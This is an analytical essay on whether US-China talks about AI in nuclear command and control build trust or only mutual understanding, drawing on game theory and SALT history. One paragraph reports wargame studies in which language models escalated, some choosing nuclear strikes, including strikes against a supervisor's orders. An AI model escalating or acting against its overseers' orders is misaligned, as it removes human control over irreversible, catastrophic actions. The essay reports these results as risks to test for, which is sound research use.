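# Do bilateral talks on AI and nuclear risk build trust, or only mutual understanding?

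## What the talks are about, and the two views of what they achieve

The United States and China hold talks on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), including the risk that AI will influence decisions about nuclear weapons. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The meeting did not settle whether such talks lead rival governments to trust each other or only leave each better informed about its adversary.

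At present there is little beyond talks. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. China has consistently refused three-way negotiations on reducing arsenals, arguing that its own is much smaller. But China's arsenal is growing. Peach (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction*, cites an estimate of 600 Chinese warheads and expects 1,000 by 2030. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that they gave no timetable. They also announced no negotiations on arms control, meaning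 agreed or reciprocal restraint in the possession, deployment or use of weapons.

### How AI enters nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to decide on and order nuclear use. AI can be used in four parts of it: early warning, intelligence analysis, decision support and launch authority.

Early-warning systems use satellites and radars to detect possible missile launches, and software to sort the signals into threats and everything else. The software learns from examples, but there are none of a full nuclear attack, so designers train it on missile tests and simulations. It may then classify a harmless pattern as an attack because nothing like it was in the training data. Designers can make the system less sensitive, but that raises the chance that it misses a real launch. A government that fears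 a surprise strike will probably prefer false alarms to a missed launch.

Intelligence analysis takes place over days or weeks. Software searches images, intercepted messages and supply movements for signs that a rival is preparing for war. The typical danger is misreading a signal. For example, a state that fears an attack may move its mobile launchers out of their garages to protect them. In overhead images, this looks much like preparation for a strike. An experienced analyst might know that the same units did this last spring. A program that reports only a match with a known pattern doesn't give its user that context, and it may not give any reasons.

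Decision support means software that summarises a situation, lists the options and perhaps ranks them. It can speed up decisions, but a leader who has ten minutes and a ranked list may feel rushed into acting. The American military is working towards such systems. Fujimoto and Benz describe Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Defense Department's strategy for joining up command across all its forces, which has three pillars: "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI belongs mainly to the second, where it processes incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command, control and communications into the same system. It is unclear how far this has got; in 2025 the US Government Accountability Office was still urging the department to develop a framework for measuring progress.

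Evidence on how language models behave as advisers or decision-makers comes from games. Fujimoto and Benz summarise an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played the military or foreign policy leaders of different nations while another model worked out the consequences of each move. All five escalated to a statistically significant degree at the start, sometimes abruptly. Peaceful moves remained more common, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. Xu and colleagues (2025) got similar results from 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders, and found that better reasoning did not remove the problem. The models in both experiments are now old, and games differ from real command posts, so the results are more useful as a list of things to test for than as a forecast.

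The case most people picture is launch authority, where a system can order or carry out a launch by itself. A government might want such a system if it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could respond. The danger is that an error, such as a false alarm from the warning software, would cause a launch because no person would check it first.

Only this last use clearly falls under the principle of human control, which holds that a person, not an AI system, decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Xi and President Joe Biden endorsed that principle in November 2024. However, a person can make the decision based on information assembled entirely by software. Bessent's formula after Shenzhen, that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved", covers more kinds of operation but requires only human involvement, not a human decision. In *How China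 and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Sun (2026) regards a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control as unrealistic and thinks both governments should also weigh its benefits. He proposes that they break the path to nuclear use into steps, look for the risks at each one, and agree on which uses neither side will accept. This agenda is sensible but demanding, because delegates would have to discuss the matters that both militaries guard most closely. Sun expects little transparency about those matters in the near term.

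### Who does the talking

Official talks, or Track 1, take place between governments. American and Chinese officials held their first such meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Delegates at this level can commit their governments, so they tend to keep to their instructions. In semi-official talks, or Track 1.5, officials attend in a private capacity and meet outside experts, which lets a government propose an idea that it can later disown. Unofficial talks, or Track 2, involve people such as academics, former officials and retired officers, but no serving officials.

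Peach, a fellow at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, reports on a Track 2 meeting in July 2025 that shows how such talks can reach governments. The Academy, Harvard University's Project on Managing the Atom and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences organised it. The American delegation went on to meetings in Beijing, saw staff at the US embassy, and on its return briefed the State Department's offices for strategic stability and for China. Officials can easily get information this way, but it is much less obvious that they come to trust the other side, because the people who got to know each other in Shanghai command no forces, and an official who reads a summary of their conversation has not met the other side.

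### What trust is, and what passes for it

Trust is a willingness to be exposed to harm by another party because one expects that party not to take advantage. A state that is open to attack only because it cannot afford defences is not showing trust, nor is a state that thinks well of its neighbour but takes no risk based on that opinion.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd, quoted on the world politics website E-International Relations, defines trust as the belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation", and mistrust as the belief that it "prefers to exploit one's cooperation". Such a belief can be stronger or weaker, and how strong it must be before a government cooperates depends on what the government has to lose. As a simplified example, suppose that restraint on both sides is worth 1 to a government, restraint that the rival exploits is worth −9, and staying armed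 and wary is worth 0. Let p be the government's estimate of the probability that the rival will reciprocate. Restraint then has an expected value of p − 9(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is above 0.9. If exploited restraint is worth −1 instead, the threshold falls to 0.5. A government whose estimate is 0.7 can therefore reasonably share its methods for testing AI models with a rival, where it has less to lose, and on the same estimate refuse to relax its nuclear alert, where it has more to lose.

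Aaron Hoffman judges trust by conduct. He says a government trusts another when it leaves its own interests to the other's discretion and expects not to be harmed. In *Building Trust*, he applies this test to the American states between 1776 and 1789, and finds trusting relationships among them under the Constitution, which replaced the looser Articles of Confederation.

Nicholas Wheeler, who studies the leaders of hostile states, defines trust as accepting vulnerability. He distinguishes calculative trust, in which each leader still weighs what the other stands to gain, from bonded trust, in which they no longer do. A review at E-International Relations explains how calculative trust may grow into bonded trust. It seldom does, and H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-4* notes that only one of the three cases in Wheeler's book *Trusting Enemies* reached bonded trust. Kydd therefore treats trust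 as a belief, Hoffman as an act of policy that makes little sense without that belief, and Wheeler as a relationship between two people. Some of the disagreement over whether talks build trust probably arises because people mean different things by the word.

Trust differs from predictability, since a government can confidently predict that a rival will cheat. The term "confidence-building measures" is therefore somewhat misleading. Notifications, data exchanges and hotlines make behaviour more predictable without limiting any weapons, and they can do so even between states that expect the worst of each other.

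Relying on checks is different from trusting the other side. Where inspectors can count every launcher, neither side has to take the other's word, and better inspection reduces the trust an agreement needs. Talks on AI cannot rely on checks to the same extent. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that experts can confirm independently, and that AI has nothing comparable so far. If both governments keep people in charge of launch decisions, it will have to be because they trust each other or because each is reluctant to hand such decisions to software. Reluctance seems the safer assumption, and it would exist even if the two governments had never spoken.

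Goodwill requires no concessions, so two leaders may like each other and still leave every missile in place. Leaders may also rely on each other's restraint without any goodwill, because each can see that the other would lose from a war.

Mutual understanding means more accurate beliefs on each side about the other's forces, procedures, fears and intentions, whether or not those beliefs are reassuring. At the July 2025 meeting, for example, Chinese participants told the Americans that people in China now see the country's existing arsenal as too small even for minimum deterrence, the policy of keeping only enough weapons to deter a first strike. They also said they were worried about Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, whose space-based interceptors might also work as weapons against satellites. The Americans conceded that the shield could be destabilising, and added that it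 would be expensive, slow to build and unlikely to work before Trump leaves office. The discussion gave the Americans good reason to expect a larger Chinese arsenal.

Two stories from the Cold War pull the notions further apart. Both come from former US officials who spoke at David Trachtenberg's symposium *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026), a gathering of critics of arms control. Susan Koch recalled the radar that the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles. Moscow denied the violation for years before it admitted the fact and dismantled enough of the radar to put it out of action. During those years of denial Americans who followed the matter were learning more about Soviet conduct, and what they learned was a reason to trust Moscow less. (The admission, when it came, may have won something back.)

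Robert Joseph tells a story about Max Kampelman, an American negotiator. In 1987, in the last days of the negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, Kampelman's Soviet counterpart asked whether his country could saw a few inches off the back of its mobile launchers and use them on farms instead of destroying them. Kampelman agreed at once. According to Joseph, the Soviets later passed the launchers to a nuclear-armed ally. Joseph told this from memory and to make a point, so the details may not be accurate. But if he is right, Kampelman trusted his counterpart while knowing very little about what the Soviet state would do.

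### The two views, and two further possibilities

Peach represents the view that talks build trust. She argues that disputes over tariffs or technology weaken communication, and that without "a foundation of trust and open dialogue" governments find it hard to negotiate on nuclear matters and are more likely to overreact to each other. In her view, dialogue therefore has to come before agreement. She thinks even a non-binding understanding, such as the 2024 one on human control, can build mutual trust, and that unofficial exchanges add to the foundation. Sun makes a similar case from the Chinese side. He hopes that work on shared dangers will turn two competitors into "co-risk bearers", and that dialogue on the ethics and law of AI will add to mutual trust. European experience offers some support. *The Puzzle of Trust in IR* credits the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe,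 a standing forum for governments on both sides of the old Cold War divide, with fostering a "propensity to trust" through confidence-building work and regular dialogue, so that its members increasingly give each other the benefit of the doubt.

The most persuasive version of the argument is that officials have no time to build trust during a crisis, so they must build it beforehand. Suppose that a warning system reports an attack and the other government says on the telephone that it has launched nothing. No one can prove that denial in ten minutes. The official who takes the call has only his judgement of the person at the other end, and any basis for that judgement would come from routine meetings years earlier, when nothing was at stake. On this view, a network of people who know each other is worth having even if their meetings never produce a document. But the advocates have supplied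 little evidence that such networks form. The participants Peach describes agreed that mistrust was dangerous and that more communication was needed, but her account contains no instance of either side taking a risk because it trusted the other.

The rival view is that talks give each side better information about the other, but the two remain adversaries. *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, an essay published in the newsletter ChinaTalk the week after the 2024 Geneva meeting, dismisses as absurd the idea that either country would voluntarily restrain its AI development before progress had obviously levelled off, but says that talks aimed at greater mutual transparency seem "at least not unhelpful". It reprints a speech that John F. Kennedy gave as a candidate in 1960, which makes the case more forcefully. Kennedy wanted better communication with a Chinese government that he considered belligerent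 and becoming more so. His reasons included learning what it was doing and avoiding being "plunged into war by a Chinese miscalculation" of American resolve.

This view is attractive because it requires so little of the other side. Neither government has to mean well or believe that the other does. Each only has to want the other not to misjudge it, as even bitter enemies do, especially when their weapons are more dangerous. A proponent can add that false beliefs kill people, whereas a lack of trust may only be expensive. However, Kennedy did not keep the two aims strictly separate. His reasons for contact also included trying to restore an old friendship with the Chinese people.

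The two views may describe stages of one process. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* attributes many failures of cooperation to policymakers who draw false conclusions about each other's motives, even though their states' aims are compatible. If so, better information ought to remove some distrust, and understanding would be a step towards trust. But in Kydd's terms, accurate information raises p only if the rival really is disposed to reciprocate, a condition that advocates of dialogue do not always state. It holds, for example, where both sides prefer joint restraint but each will restrain itself only if it expects the other to. If the rival instead intends to exploit any restraint, accurate information rightly lowers p. Distrust can also persist because policymakers who are sure of an enemy's hostility may dismiss cooperative gestures as tricks.

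Talks may also produce neither trust nor understanding. Michaela Dodge argued at Trachtenberg's symposium that hostile states need fewer weapons once they truly reconcile, but that negotiating about weapons never reconciles them. She adopted the strategist Colin Gray's conclusion that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant". She also argued that focusing on the process distracts from what the adversary wants. She cited a former US ambassador who credited the New START negotiations with much of the improvement in relations with Russia, and asked how much that improvement mattered when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and caught Washington off guard. If she is right, the talks left Americans understanding Russia less well than before.

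Governments' motives are a further reason for doubt. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that governments negotiate for disarmament, stability or advantage, and often for several of these at once. A delegation seeking advantage will try to learn a lot and reveal as little as it can, and some of what it reveals may be false. But the study also weakens Dodge's case, because its main example of mixed motives, the Nixon administration's negotiation of the anti-ballistic missile treaty, ended in an agreement. Dodge's examples show that treaties did not prevent later hostility, but the negotiators may still have learned from the talks, so someone who values talks only for their information could accept most of her history.

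### What trust would look like in practice

Governments readily announce trust and understanding, so what officials do is better evidence than what they say. Four kinds of conduct can suggest trust, but none is conclusive, because a government that wanted only information would sometimes behave the same way.

| Sign | What would count towards trust | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of channels in a crisis | Officials call early and act on the answer before their own sensors confirm it | They call to gather information and act only on their own data |
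| Talks that survive a quarrel | Neither side suspends talks to punish the other over an unrelated dispute | Each would lose a source of information by walking out |
| Disclosure without immediate return | A government reveals an accident or a weakness that the other could use against it | It reveals a strength that it wants the other to fear |
| Fewer hedges against betrayal | A government gives up a safeguard that it could have kept | The safeguard had become too expensive, or inspection had made it unnecessary |

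Scholars disagree about whether safeguards in an agreement are a sign of distrust or a source of trust. Stiles, in *Trust and Hedging in International Relations*, studied the smallest European states over several centuries and found that most of them hedge instead of trusting, accepting only arrangements with protections such as opt-out clauses. Hoffman argues almost the reverse, that trusting relationships emerge from agreements which protect governments against domination, guarantee them a voice in joint decisions and offer them concessions to calm opponents at home. How safeguards change over the years is a better guide to trust than whether they exist. If two governments drop them as they gain experience of each other, trust is a plausible reason, but if they keep adding more, it is hard to argue that trust is growing.

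By that measure the week of the Shenzhen meeting was not encouraging. On 16 November, three days before the two presidents met, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times reported Bessent's insistence that the understanding on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", and the chip rules are arguably more an economic weapon than a hedge. But they would also limit what the Chinese military could field if the understanding failed. As for using channels in a crisis, Trump and Xi had agreed in September to create one for urgent messages about AI incidents, but the two governments had yet to settle the details on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

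## How talks convey information, and when it can be believed

A channel for urgent messages is of little use unless the people at each end can believe what they hear. Rivals often can't, even when both would gain from honesty. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why two governments that know how much harm a war would do don't negotiate a settlement both would prefer. If they disagree about who would win, or misjudge what the other will fight for, they could in principle correct the mistake by sharing what they know. He argues that they don't because each government has private knowledge of its own forces and resolve, and has reasons to misrepresent both.

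### Why rivals misrepresent themselves

A government may deter a challenge or win a concession by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight. It may instead hide its strength, because an enemy that knew about a weapon or a plan could prepare for it. A government that is ready for war may also hide that to avoid looking like the aggressor. Delegates discussing AI in early warning would face similar temptations. They might overstate how reliable their software is and keep quiet about the conditions in which it fails, since a rival could create those conditions on purpose.

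Fearon's model shows how such incentives can make conversation worthless. A challenger seizes part of a disputed territory, and a defender either accepts the loss or fights. The challenger does not know how bad a war would be for the defender. Seizing more benefits the challenger if the defender accepts, but it also makes war more likely. Unless the challenger is very afraid of war, it will seize enough to run some risk of one. In a version with talks, the defender first announces which interests it would fight for. If the challenger believed such announcements, even a defender unwilling to fight would make the most threatening one, because it would then lose the least territory. The challenger knows this, so it ignores the announcement and seizes as much as it would have without it.

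Game theorists call such an announcement cheap talk because the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it, so both honest and dishonest parties can do so. Powell (2006) describes the underlying problem as private information combined with incentives to misrepresent it. Without those incentives, the two governments could tell each other what they know.

The weeks before the First World War are an extreme example of how hard it can be to tell a sincere warning from a bluff. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but it had little effect in Berlin, where Secretary of State Jagow had predicted three days earlier that there would be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". When the German ambassador in London began to report that Britain might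 join the war, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg worried that the British and French thought Germany's own warnings were a bluff and were bluffing in return.

Bethmann was also concealing his intentions. He did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, partly because he needed the Social Democrats' support at home, so he avoided asking the British directly what they would do and pretended to go along with their proposal for a conference. In Fearon's account, the British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become much harder to back down.

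Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese were better informed, because they had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses in the region and knew how much their own army had improved. If they had explained this, the Russians might have made the concessions they had refused throughout 1903. But the Russians would presumably also have learned which weaknesses to fix, and Japan's chances depended on striking first.

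Even perfect honesty would not prevent every war. *The Purposes of Arms Control* quotes Robert Jervis's observation that a theory of how arms control prevents war must rest on a theory of why wars happen. Fearon's other main explanation for war is the commitment problem, in which two governments can see a settlement that both prefer to war but expect one of them to have a reason to break it later. A declining power may believe everything a rising power says about its present aims and still fear what the rising power will want in ten years. More information about forces and procedures does little to reduce that fear. The problem may be particularly serious in AI, where a promise made about this year's systems must still hold when next year's are built.

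### When cheap talk can still inform

In Fearon's model, every defender, weak or strong, wants the same reaction from the challenger. But words alone can convey some information when the speaker's and listener's interests partly overlap, and the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much in 1982.

Their standard example is easy to apply to diplomacy. Suppose one government has found a fault in its warning software. Only that government knows the fault's severity, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Its rival must choose, on the same scale, how far to stand down its own forces as a precaution, and wants the precaution to match the severity. The government with the fault always wants 0.1 more precaution than that. Each government's loss grows with the square of the difference between the precaution taken and the precaution it wants.

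If the government reported an exact figure, it would be tempted to add a little, so the rival could not trust the figure. But it can credibly say whether the fault is above or below 0.3. The rival will then stand down by 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. A government whose fault is exactly 0.3 wants the rival to stand down by 0.4, and both reactions are equally far from that. With a smaller fault it prefers the lower reaction and with a larger one the higher, so it has no reason to lie. If the gap between what the two sides want rises from 0.1 to 0.25, no statement is credible. Diplomatic language, whose vagueness exasperates outsiders, may sometimes be as precise as it can credibly be, given the speaker's interests.

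Later scholars of diplomacy have looked for ways that talk can convey information even in an open dispute. Anne Sartori argues that it can because governments care about their reputations. A government caught bluffing is less likely to be believed in the next dispute, so governments will sometimes admit that they don't care enough about a minor issue to fight over it, in order to be believed on a major one. Fearon accepts that this can work if governments meet often enough in similar situations. Robert Trager points to how the listener may respond. A government that receives a private threat may arm itself or look for allies, and one that makes a large demand gives up some chance of getting a smaller one. Because of these consequences, a government that didn't mean its threat or demand would often rather not make it.

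Kristopher Ramsay has studied talks that either side can decline to enter, where a statement can influence whether bargaining happens and on what terms. Fearon cites a similar result from economics, in which Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed that a party can credibly signal by talk alone that it wants to negotiate seriously, because looking eager affects the price it gets.

Most of this research concerns threats and demands, where the speaker wants to look determined. In talks about AI and nuclear weapons, the speaker more often wants to look harmless, so the listener faces a different problem.

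### The assurance problem

In an assurance problem, both sides prefer joint restraint, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to. In an invented example, two governments are each deciding whether to keep a certain kind of AI system out of their nuclear forces, and neither can check what the other has done. The table shows how much one of them values each outcome.

| | The rival restrains itself | The rival does not |
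|---|---|---|
| The government restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| The government does not | 3 | 1 |

Let q be the government's estimate of the chance that the rival restrains itself. Restraining itself is then worth 4q to the government on average, and not restraining itself is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. Restraint is the better choice only if q is greater than one half.

A promise of restraint does not help much here, because the government gains from its rival's restraint whether or not it restrains itself. If it does, the rival's restraint raises its payoff from 0 to 4, and if it doesn't, from 1 to 3. It therefore wants the rival to believe its promise even if it plans to break it, and the rival can work this out.

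Now assume that trustworthy rivals restrain themselves and untrustworthy ones do not, because they would rather exploit another state's restraint than match it. The government initially gives its rival a 0.40 chance of being trustworthy, which is too low for the government to restrain itself. It then observes whether the rival makes a reassuring statement or takes a step that would disadvantage a hostile state, such as dismantling a weapon that is mainly useful for a first strike.

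| What the government observes | Share of trustworthy rivals who would do this | Share of untrustworthy rivals who would do this | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reassuring statement | 95% | 90% | 0.41 |
| No statement | 5% | 10% | 0.25 |
| The costly step | 60% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Refusal of the step | 40% | 90% | 0.23 |

The figures can be checked by counting 100 such rivals, of whom 40 are trustworthy and 60 are not. The costly step is taken by 24 trustworthy and 6 untrustworthy rivals, so a rival that takes it has a 24 in 30, or 0.80, chance of being trustworthy. The statement is made by 38 trustworthy and 54 untrustworthy rivals, so hearing it raises the government's estimate only from 0.40 to about 0.41. A rival's failure to make the statement is more informative, because nearly all rivals make it. One practical use of a declaration such as the 2024 one on human control may be that,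 once it has become routine, other governments notice when one stops repeating it.

The example also shows numerically how accurate information can lower trust. Of the 100 rivals, 70 refuse the costly step, so the government is more likely to end up with an estimate of 0.23 than 0.80. Its average estimate across the 30 cases at 0.80 and the 70 at 0.23 is still 0.40. Any evidence that a government interprets correctly will likewise leave its estimate unchanged on average. An advocate who expects dialogue to raise the estimate must therefore believe that the rival is more likely to be trustworthy than the government's figure of 0.40. If 70 of the 100 rivals were trustworthy, the average estimate would rise to 0.49.

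The information still has value. Without it, the government stays unrestrained and has an expected payoff of 1.80. If the government can watch for the costly step, it restrains itself only when it sees one, and its expected payoff rises to 1.98, even though what it learns will usually be bad news. The statement adds nothing to the 1.80, because the government would stay unrestrained at either 0.41 or 0.25. Someone who values talks only for their information would therefore want to know whether anything a delegate might say could change what the government does.

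The assumed percentages are the example's weak point. An official who suspects that half of all untrustworthy rivals would take the costly step as a trick estimates the chance that the rival is trustworthy at 0.44 instead of 0.80, and still refuses restraint. The example also assumes that a trustworthy rival always restrains itself, although it has the same fears as the official. If it does so only six times in ten, even a 0.80 chance that it is trustworthy gives a 0.48 chance of restraint, just below the threshold. Each side therefore has to reassure the other.

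### Signals that can reassure

A costly signal is an act that a party with hostile aims would be less willing to take than one without them. An act that was equally burdensome for both would not distinguish them, because a hostile government has at least as much to gain from winning its rival's confidence. Fearon lists five usual methods of making a foreign policy announcement costly: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops abroad, and making it politically damaging at home to back down. All five can help a government prove its resolve. But several would frighten a rival looking for evidence of restraint, and Fearon warns that costly signals of resolve can increase the risk of war.

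Andrew Kydd applied the idea to reassurance, most fully in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. He argues that a reassuring step must be large enough to deter a government that wants to exploit others from taking it, but small enough that a trustworthy government, which still fears being exploited, will take it. The right size is hard to find, and a trustworthy government that refuses too large a step will look hostile. His main example is Mikhail Gorbachev's unilateral steps in the late 1980s.

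Talks can help identify such a step, for instance by revealing which weapons the other side fears most. A delegate can also take one during the talks by disclosing something that a hostile government would have kept secret. But a delegation can attend talks for years without sending any such signal.

### What the two sides learned in SALT

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the first sustained negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union on limiting their nuclear arms, opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Began*, the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, began by saying that limits on strategic weapons were in both countries' interest. By the standards of the example above, this was cheap talk, because a delegation seeking military advantage could have said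 the same.

The delegations then worked almost entirely in private. *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment Part II* (Anderson, 2021) describes how reporters from around the world came to Helsinki, received bland American press releases and nothing from the Soviets, and left to cover other stories. Secrecy removed one of the means on Fearon's list, because a negotiator who breaks a promise the public never heard is not punished at home. It may also have helped the delegates speak frankly.

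Much of the information about military forces went from the American side to Soviet diplomats, and it concerned the Soviet Union's own arsenal. These diplomats usually received only cursory briefings about their country's military capabilities. According to Anderson, Soviet military officials complained to their American counterparts that the US side kept bringing up details of the Soviet arsenal that even ambassadors appointed by Moscow were not supposed to know. Since the Americans already knew these details, the officers were probably trying to keep them from their own civilians. A diplomat who knew how many missiles his country had, and of what kind, could ask why it needed more.

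The Americans probably learned little about the size of the Soviet arsenal from the talks, since they had brought so much of the data themselves. They did learn something about how the Soviets made decisions. The Soviet officers' grievance showed how little their own ambassadors knew, and the officers had no obvious reason to invent it, so it is more believable than most of what delegates said across the table. The Americans learned from it that a Soviet diplomat's assurance about Soviet weapons might be sincere and still be wrong. Anyone who hears a foreign ministry's assurances about military AI today has the same reason to ask what its diplomats have been told.

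The Soviet military also controlled doctrine. When US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara urged Premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967 to give up a race in missile defences, Kosygin replied angrily, in ChinaTalk's account, that "defense is moral, aggression is immoral". According to the Foreign Service Journal (2020), the Communist Party's leaders were probably hearing for the first time, in any detail, how missile defences could affect the other side's offensive forces. By May 1972, when President Richard Nixon and General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Soviet leadership had accepted the need to limit both missile defences and offensive forces.

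The strategist Lawrence Freedman has a simpler explanation for this change of mind than the influence of the talks. In a 2023 interview with Schneider, *Lawrence Freedman on Strategy*, he says that both governments had concluded that attackers could overwhelm any missile defence, for instance with decoys and several warheads on each missile. He thinks SALT confirmed this conclusion but did not produce it. The two accounts are compatible if Soviet engineers already knew that defences would fail, and party leaders, who had never had to consider this technical judgement, learned from the Americans at the talks why it mattered.

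Proposals could reveal more than explanations. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger insisted on linking limits on missile defences to limits on offensive missiles, and used the American Safeguard defence programme as leverage. In December 1970 the Soviet government formally proposed agreeing on defences first and leaving offensive weapons for later. *Nixon and Arms Control* points out that this would have let it keep modernising its missiles. Trager's argument about demands applies here, because by asking for one agreement and putting off the other, the Soviet side disclosed which programme it most wanted to protect.

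### What stayed hidden

Rivals found it harder to learn about each other's plans for future weapons than about existing weapons. The Interim Agreement on offensive arms, signed together with the ABM Treaty, did not prevent the spread of MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target. Arms Control Wonk's *SALT I, Fifty Years On* calls the agreement "riddled with loopholes". A rival can learn from a loophole where a government wanted to keep its freedom, but not how the government will use that freedom, which is what the rival most needs to know.

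Negotiation can even add to the uncertainty. In *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management*, Nelson (2018) writes that delegates may doubt the other side's data, suspect it of using the talks to extract information, or suspect that it wants a treaty to lock in an advantage. She finds that such doubts plagued the first SALT talks. The delegates also had trouble estimating how much protection a missile defence would give, so even full disclosure would have left them with a hard technical argument. Nelson argues that negotiators facing such uncertainty fall back on shortcuts such as planning for the worst case. This is consistent with Fearon's argument, since a delegate who expects the other side to misrepresent itself will discount true statements along with false ones.

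Intentions were the hardest to judge. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) reviews the work of recent historians who argue that Washington used SALT far more competitively than the usual story of a shared search for stability suggests. James Cameron, a historian at King's College London, likewise finds that the search for stability does not fully explain the talks, because American leaders also had to protect their commitments to allies. If they are right, a Soviet delegate who listened only to American speeches about common interests would have partly misunderstood American aims. Americans also disagreed about Soviet aims. Supporters of the 1972 agreements had presented them as proof that both governments understood the danger of nuclear war in the same way, and the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* was still disputing that claim in 1979.

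### Was the information the main gain?

Freedman returned to these questions in an essay, *SALT 50 Years On: Strategic Theory and Arms Control*, in the IISS journal *Survival* 64.2 (2022). In a discussion of the essay with Schneider, he said that it was good for the two sides to talk and that they "did learn quite a lot about each other". One could argue from this that information was the main gain, because the limits on offensive weapons were weak and the limits on defences confirmed what engineers on both sides already believed.

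Freedman, however, suspects that the situation would have stabilised without the talks, and he doubts that strategic arms control calmed it. His reason fits the lesson of the invented example. Once the negotiators turned to offensive weapons, they needed a way to compare two very different arsenals, so strategists developed a theory that neither side should appear stronger on any visible measure. Freedman considers the theory contrived, because each country could destroy the other regardless. But it made every measure politically important and started more arguments than it settled. He thinks it led to the rise of the Committee on the Present Danger, an American group that campaigned in the 1970s against what it saw as growing Soviet superiority. The two sides could compare their forces more closely than before, and many Americans became more suspicious. He concedes that Congress would probably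 have demanded that the United States keep up with Soviet numbers anyway, so the talks may have shaped how Americans described their alarm rather than caused it.

The SALT talks may have mattered chiefly because they ended in rules, rather than for the information they conveyed. Hassner (1973), in *SALT, ou le triomphe de l'« arms control »*, saw some truth both in the view that the agreements began a process of disarmament and in the view that they were a sham. But he thought their value was mostly political, because they changed what the nuclear balance meant by making it a contractual relationship. *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I*, which reviews progress after the Vladivostok agreement of November 1974, finds no substantial controls on existing or planned weapons. But it counts as essential progress that the negotiators had resolved several disputes, including one over compensation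 for British and French nuclear-armed submarines. The Wilson Center's *The 1972 Moscow Summit* stresses the arrangements for monitoring and sharing information, on which later negotiators could build. On this reading, talks that never reached an agreement would have been worth much less.

This is a serious objection to the case for talking for its own sake, but it is partly a disagreement about timing. Monitoring arrangements also produce information, and for longer than a conversation does. Unlike conversation, they provide a way to check that information, so the listener no longer has to wonder why the speaker is offering it.

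*SALT II and the strategic balance*, written six years into the process, was harsher. It found it debatable whether SALT had any justification beyond its own existence, and remarked that "even unproductive institutions can be costly to dismantle". That judgement is defensible for the arms limits agreed in 1972, but it overlooks that Soviet diplomats learned from the Americans what weapons their own country had.

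## How repeated negotiation creates networks of experts and officials

At the SALT talks, Soviet diplomats met Americans who knew more about Soviet missiles than they did, which could have happened at a single meeting. The argument for regular meetings is that the same people come back, learn each other's reasoning, and may form an epistemic community, a network of specialists who share concepts and causal beliefs and carry them into policy. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Emanuel Adler (1992) writes that members of such a community share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want enacted, but he does not list trust.

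### From meetings to policy

For talks to change policy in this way, experts from rival countries must meet repeatedly and develop technical concepts that both sides can use. Individuals must earn reputations for candour, and some must gain access to decision-makers, who must then change the policy.

The process can break down at any point. A government can end the meetings by withholding money or visas. People who use the same word may mean different things by it and not notice for years. Reputations for candour form slowly where the facts are secret, because it is hard to tell a frank colleague from a practised liar until somebody can check what they say. Experts who meet foreigners can also lose access at home. The Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both Cold War blocs met from 1957, aroused suspicion on both sides. According to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in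 *Article Review Forum No. 852*, some American critics called Pugwash a Communist front, while Soviet hawks thought it served Western imperialism. Officials who meet with an expert may still base their decisions on other grounds.

If each of the five steps independently had a 70% chance of succeeding, the whole process would have about a 17% chance. Supporters of dialogue can answer that governments need not rely on a single network. With three independent networks, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 42%. But real networks are not fully independent, because one bad year between the two governments can stop all of them at once.

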